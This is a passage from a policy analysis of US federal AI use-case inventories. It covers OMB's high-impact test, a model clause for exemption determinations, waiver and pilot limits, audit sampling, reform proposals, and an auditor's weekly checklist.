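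A drafter could cover secret systems by extending the two-part list that GAO suggested for the IRS's criminal investigators. The detailed part would be a sealed annex that inspectors general and the relevant congressional committees would read. Each agency should hold its own annex, because the contents would be valuable to a spy or a criminal gang. Agencies may put too much in the annex, so an inspector general needs cleared staff to check what belongs there.

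### How much the AI has to matter

The principal-basis test reserves safeguards for decisions that rest heavily on AI, but agencies in the same department can apply it differently. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) classed tools as not high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) kept the high-impact label on its tools even though it noted that their output was not the "sole basis." CBP's reading is closer to OMB's wording, "a principal basis."

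The alternative is to ask whether the AI influences the decision, as OMB did for listed uses in 2024 and as Canada does. Officials can answer that question more easily, but this test covers many more tools. Even under the current test, the 215 high-impact uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) include a call-center voice bot, as Government Executive (2026) reported.

A reasonable compromise is to apply the influence test only to a list of consequential purposes and let agencies argue that a particular tool is harmless. Agencies would then write more determinations, so the rules for them would matter more.

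### A model clause for determinations

> An agency must apply the minimum practices to any AI use for a listed purpose if staff use its output in handling individual cases, unless the agency determines that the output does not materially change whether, when or how it acts on anyone's case. The responsible official must describe what the AI produces and what staff do with it, and support the determination with evidence from records or a test. A second official, who neither manages the system nor depends on it to meet a target, must review the evidence and sign. Within 30 days, the agency must publish the determination beside the inventory entry, leaving out only details that the law protects. If the entry is secret, the agency must add the determination to a public count. The determination expires after two years, or sooner if the system or its use changes significantly.

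The second item is the main change, because an agency could no longer rely on just saying that a human decides. People may dispute what counts as "materially", but the agency can settle many of these disputes by having officials decide some cases without seeing the AI's output.

The largest agencies could get the second signature from the AI governance boards that OMB already requires, which include people responsible for privacy and civil rights. A small agency may have to borrow a reviewer. The second official could still sign without reading, which is one reason to publish the evidence.

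The clause applies to a meeting transcriber when staff use it for benefit interviews, but not when they use it for internal meetings, because those don't serve a listed purpose. The agency could justify a determination by showing that officers check the transcript against the recording before they rely on it.

The clause would also apply when a manager turns on captions for a deaf employee's performance review and files the transcript, because employment is on OMB's list. Nobody is likely to object to that use, but the agency would have to write a determination for it. One determination could cover all such meetings.

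A fraud flag that sends a benefit claim to an investigator changes when the claimant gets paid, so the agency couldn't write a determination exempting it. Small Business Administration managers told their inspector general that a loan-fraud pilot wasn't high-impact. Under this test, they would have had to show that a flag made no difference to the borrower.

But suppose another tool flags a mistyped bank account number and prompts a clerk to call the claimant. The tool delays the payment briefly and may save the claimant weeks, yet it would need the full safeguards. If the drafter exempted tools that only help people, most agencies would say that most of their tools qualify. It may be better to keep the requirement and make the assessment for such a tool very short.

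A **face-matching app used by police** fails the second item for a similar reason. Officers act on matches even though an agency may call them only leads, and a wrong match could get someone detained. The agency would have to test the app on photographs like those officers take in the street. Software that compares faces to find duplicate prisoner records is similar but harmless. The agency could obtain a determination for it by showing that clerks confirm each match with fingerprints before merging two files.

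The extra work looks manageable. If a tenth of the 3,056 unflagged entries in the 2025 inventory needed a determination and each took one person a week, the work would occupy about seven people across the government for a year. Waiting for the second signature could be a bigger problem, particularly for a program office with a backlog of claims.

### End dates for waivers and pilots

Waivers could have a fixed end date, as the 2024 extensions did, and expire after a year unless a more senior official renewed them for new reasons. But an expiry date could force a hospital to switch off a useful warning system because someone missed a deadline. Notifying the agency head 60 days before a waiver expires would reduce that risk.

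A drafter could also rule out waivers for some practices. In testimony, the nonprofit Upturn criticized the draft of the 2024 memo for giving agencies "significant leeway" to waive safeguards. It wanted mandatory testing for discrimination, and noted that researchers had used such testing to find ways to reduce racial disparities in IRS audit selection. A ban on waiving tests would be hard to follow in an emergency, when an agency may need a translation tool the same day.

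For pilots, OMB could replace "limited scale and duration" with numbers, such as one year and 5,000 people. These limits would suit a chatbot but not a tool that predicts rare events. The VA's REACH VET program uses predictive models to find veterans at high risk of suicide, and a small one-year trial of a similar model might see too few cases to show whether it helped. The agency should be able to run a longer pilot if it publishes a calculation of how many cases it needs.

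### Counting and sampling what agencies exempt

An agency with no AI already has to tell OMB and post a notice saying so. A mandate could also require agencies to report and post a signed yearly count of the uses they excluded as research or national security, withheld, waived, certified as pilots or classed as not high-impact. The IRS already marks sensitive and research uses on its internal list. Small counts could reveal something about a small unit, so a department could publish only its total. The main limitation is that agencies can't count systems they have never catalogued, including software that follows human-written rules.

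The number of exemptions doesn't show whether they were justified. To find that out, someone outside the agency has to read a sample of them. Suppose GAO picked 30 of the 110 determinations in the 2025 inventories at random. If nine of the 110 were wrong, the sample would miss all nine only about one time in 20, so finding no errors in it would be good evidence that there were few overall.

Random sampling works much less well for the thousands of ordinary entries. If 1% of them were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would include none of the mislabeled entries about three times in four. The reviewer should instead search the ordinary entries for listed purposes and read every match. Reviewers also need access to the underlying files and time to read them. GAO's review of the IRS took nearly two years, although it covered much more than labels.

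### When an agency misses a deadline

OMB's penalty for a high-impact system without safeguards is that the agency must stop using it. This protects people if the system is harmful, but they lose a useful tool if it works well. It also gives the agency a reason to relabel the system as not high-impact instead of adding the safeguards. OMB's instructions set no penalty for failing to publish an inventory, although the SBA went four years without publishing one.

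Agencies are often slow to act on auditors' recommendations. In its 2023 review, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and several agencies still hadn't corrected their inventories the following year. A stronger option is to bar an agency from buying new AI until it has filed its inventory. This would leave existing services running and get the attention of the officials who want the purchases. But the agencies with the fewest staff would be the most likely to miss the deadline, so the mandate should include help for them first. OMB could also publish the names of late agencies at almost no cost.

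### Proposals now on offer

Most reformers want agencies to publish better entries. Brookings recommends a permanent identification number for each use, complete risk fields, and a yearly public assessment by each agency of how its AI use has changed. It also wants a single public website for current and past documents. It argues that public skepticism makes AI harder to adopt, and that collecting documents agencies already publish would not add to their reporting burden.

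In its *Comments on OMB 2023 0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023), the Center for Democracy & Technology asked for inventories to show each use's risk status and any waiver, and to include the impact assessments. Anex-Ries's later brief for the center lists ten kinds of information that every entry should include, among them the reasons for the risk level, the name of a senior official, how and how often people review the output, and a plan for switching the system off. The brief emphasizes the reasons for the risk level because that level determines how much scrutiny a system gets.

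Anex-Ries also suggests listing a new system within a set period, such as 60 days from first use. Under a 60-day deadline, ICE would have had to list its Mobile Fortify app by July 2025, six months before it did. The brief recommends listing every system, but ten kinds of information would be excessive for an email sorter. A drafter could require all ten for systems with listed purposes and three or four for the rest.

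The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025), a coalition letter, asked OMB to keep the inventories at their 2024 level of detail. The signatories noted that the first Trump administration had started the inventories. In an accompanying statement, Langevin (2025) argued that people need confidence in government AI before they can fully benefit from it. OMB kept the inventories but dropped some details, including contract numbers.

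In a 2026 analysis for the federation, Langevin puts more emphasis on staff and money. Langevin argues that agencies with different missions should be free to judge risks differently but should follow consistent procedures. The analysis cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under the main federal AI rules. Since then, the government has lost many of the people who would do this work, with 317,000 federal employees leaving in 2025.

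GAO's proposals are the most specific. It made eight recommendations to the IRS, including checking the quality of inventory entries, telling staff clearly which tools belong in the inventory, and planning how to fill skill gaps. The IRS agreed to all eight. GAO also recommended that OMB name known privacy risks, and that it share information or issue guidance on matters such as how privacy impact assessments should deal with AI. Better privacy assessments would also help outsiders find systems missing from the inventories. OMB did not comment on the draft report, and GAO lists both recommendations as open.

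The House Small Business Committee's bill of May 2026 would require the SBA to report on its AI use every year. As FedScoop describes it, the bill covers only that agency and doesn't change OMB's high-impact test. A bill to renew the inventory law could do much more by putting the determination rules and the yearly counts into statute, where a new OMB memo couldn't remove them.

### The case for lighter duties

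Administration officials think the rules are already too burdensome. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" in a White House (2025) announcement of the new memos. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" who should not be overseeing layers of bureaucracy. Agencies do have many requirements to follow. GAO's list of federal AI requirements includes at least five laws and six executive orders.

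The agencies' plans only partly support this complaint. FedScoop found that the barriers agencies named in 2025 were mainly poor data, old IT systems, and a lack of skilled staff and resources, much as in the year before. Agencies may be reluctant to criticize OMB's rules in a plan they have to send to OMB. But Brookings, which drew on interviews and public comments, also pointed mostly to other barriers, such as a risk-averse culture and slow approvals for security and purchasing.

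Brookings also found that a law meant to limit paperwork can make agencies wait six to nine months for approval to survey the public. The wait can delay a safeguard, the public feedback that OMB wants agencies to collect on high-impact AI. Congress could exempt short AI feedback forms from the approval process, which would reduce agencies' work without weakening protection.

The more serious objection is that wide coverage leads to box-ticking. IRS staff found that checking an inventory entry properly meant meeting the people who ran the system, and they stopped doing these checks when they lost colleagues. More entries with the same staff would mean less attention to each. Australia has had a similar problem with its agencies' AI transparency statements. According to Region (2026), a report there recommended changing the standard so that agencies couldn't comply only "formally," without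 giving meaningful information. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026), which wants broad inventories, describes US agencies' record as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice."

This is a good reason to ask fewer questions about low-risk systems, but they should still be listed, because a short entry takes little time and lets outsiders spot systems wrongly labeled low-risk.

Staff cuts can also weaken an agency's case for an exemption. Agencies often justify exemptions by saying that a person reviews the AI's output, and an agency without enough reviewers can't honestly say so. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Agriculture Department considers keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

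### An auditor's week

This order of work assumes one auditor, one agency and no inside access.

1. **Monday.** File the FOIA request first, because the answer may take months. Ask for the full list the agency sent to OMB, its determinations and waivers, and a count of withheld uses. Then save every version of the agency's inventory, including old ones from web archives, and mark each entry whose purpose fits OMB's 15 categories or its longer 2024 lists.
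2. **Tuesday.** Check the marked entries. Each should have a high-impact label or a published determination with reasons. Look for pilots more than a year old, blank or "in-progress" safeguards on deployed systems, and labels that changed near a deadline.
3. **Wednesday.** Search for missing systems, starting with contracts for the agency's investigative and fraud units. Use words for what a tool does, such as "matching" or "scoring," and then read the privacy assessments that the inventory doesn't link to.
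4. **Thursday.** Choose the five to ten systems that could do people the most harm. For each one, send the agency a specific question, such as what officers do when a face doesn't match, or which exclusion explains a missing entry.
5. **Friday.** Write up each system with the rule that applies, the evidence and the agency's reply, if there is one. Call a system an omission only if no exclusion seems to apply and it could not simply have been withheld. Otherwise, describe it as unexplained.

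An auditor who has only one day should save the latest inventory and do Tuesday's checks on the marked entries. If the agency is small or has published almost nothing, Wednesday's search is a better use of the day.
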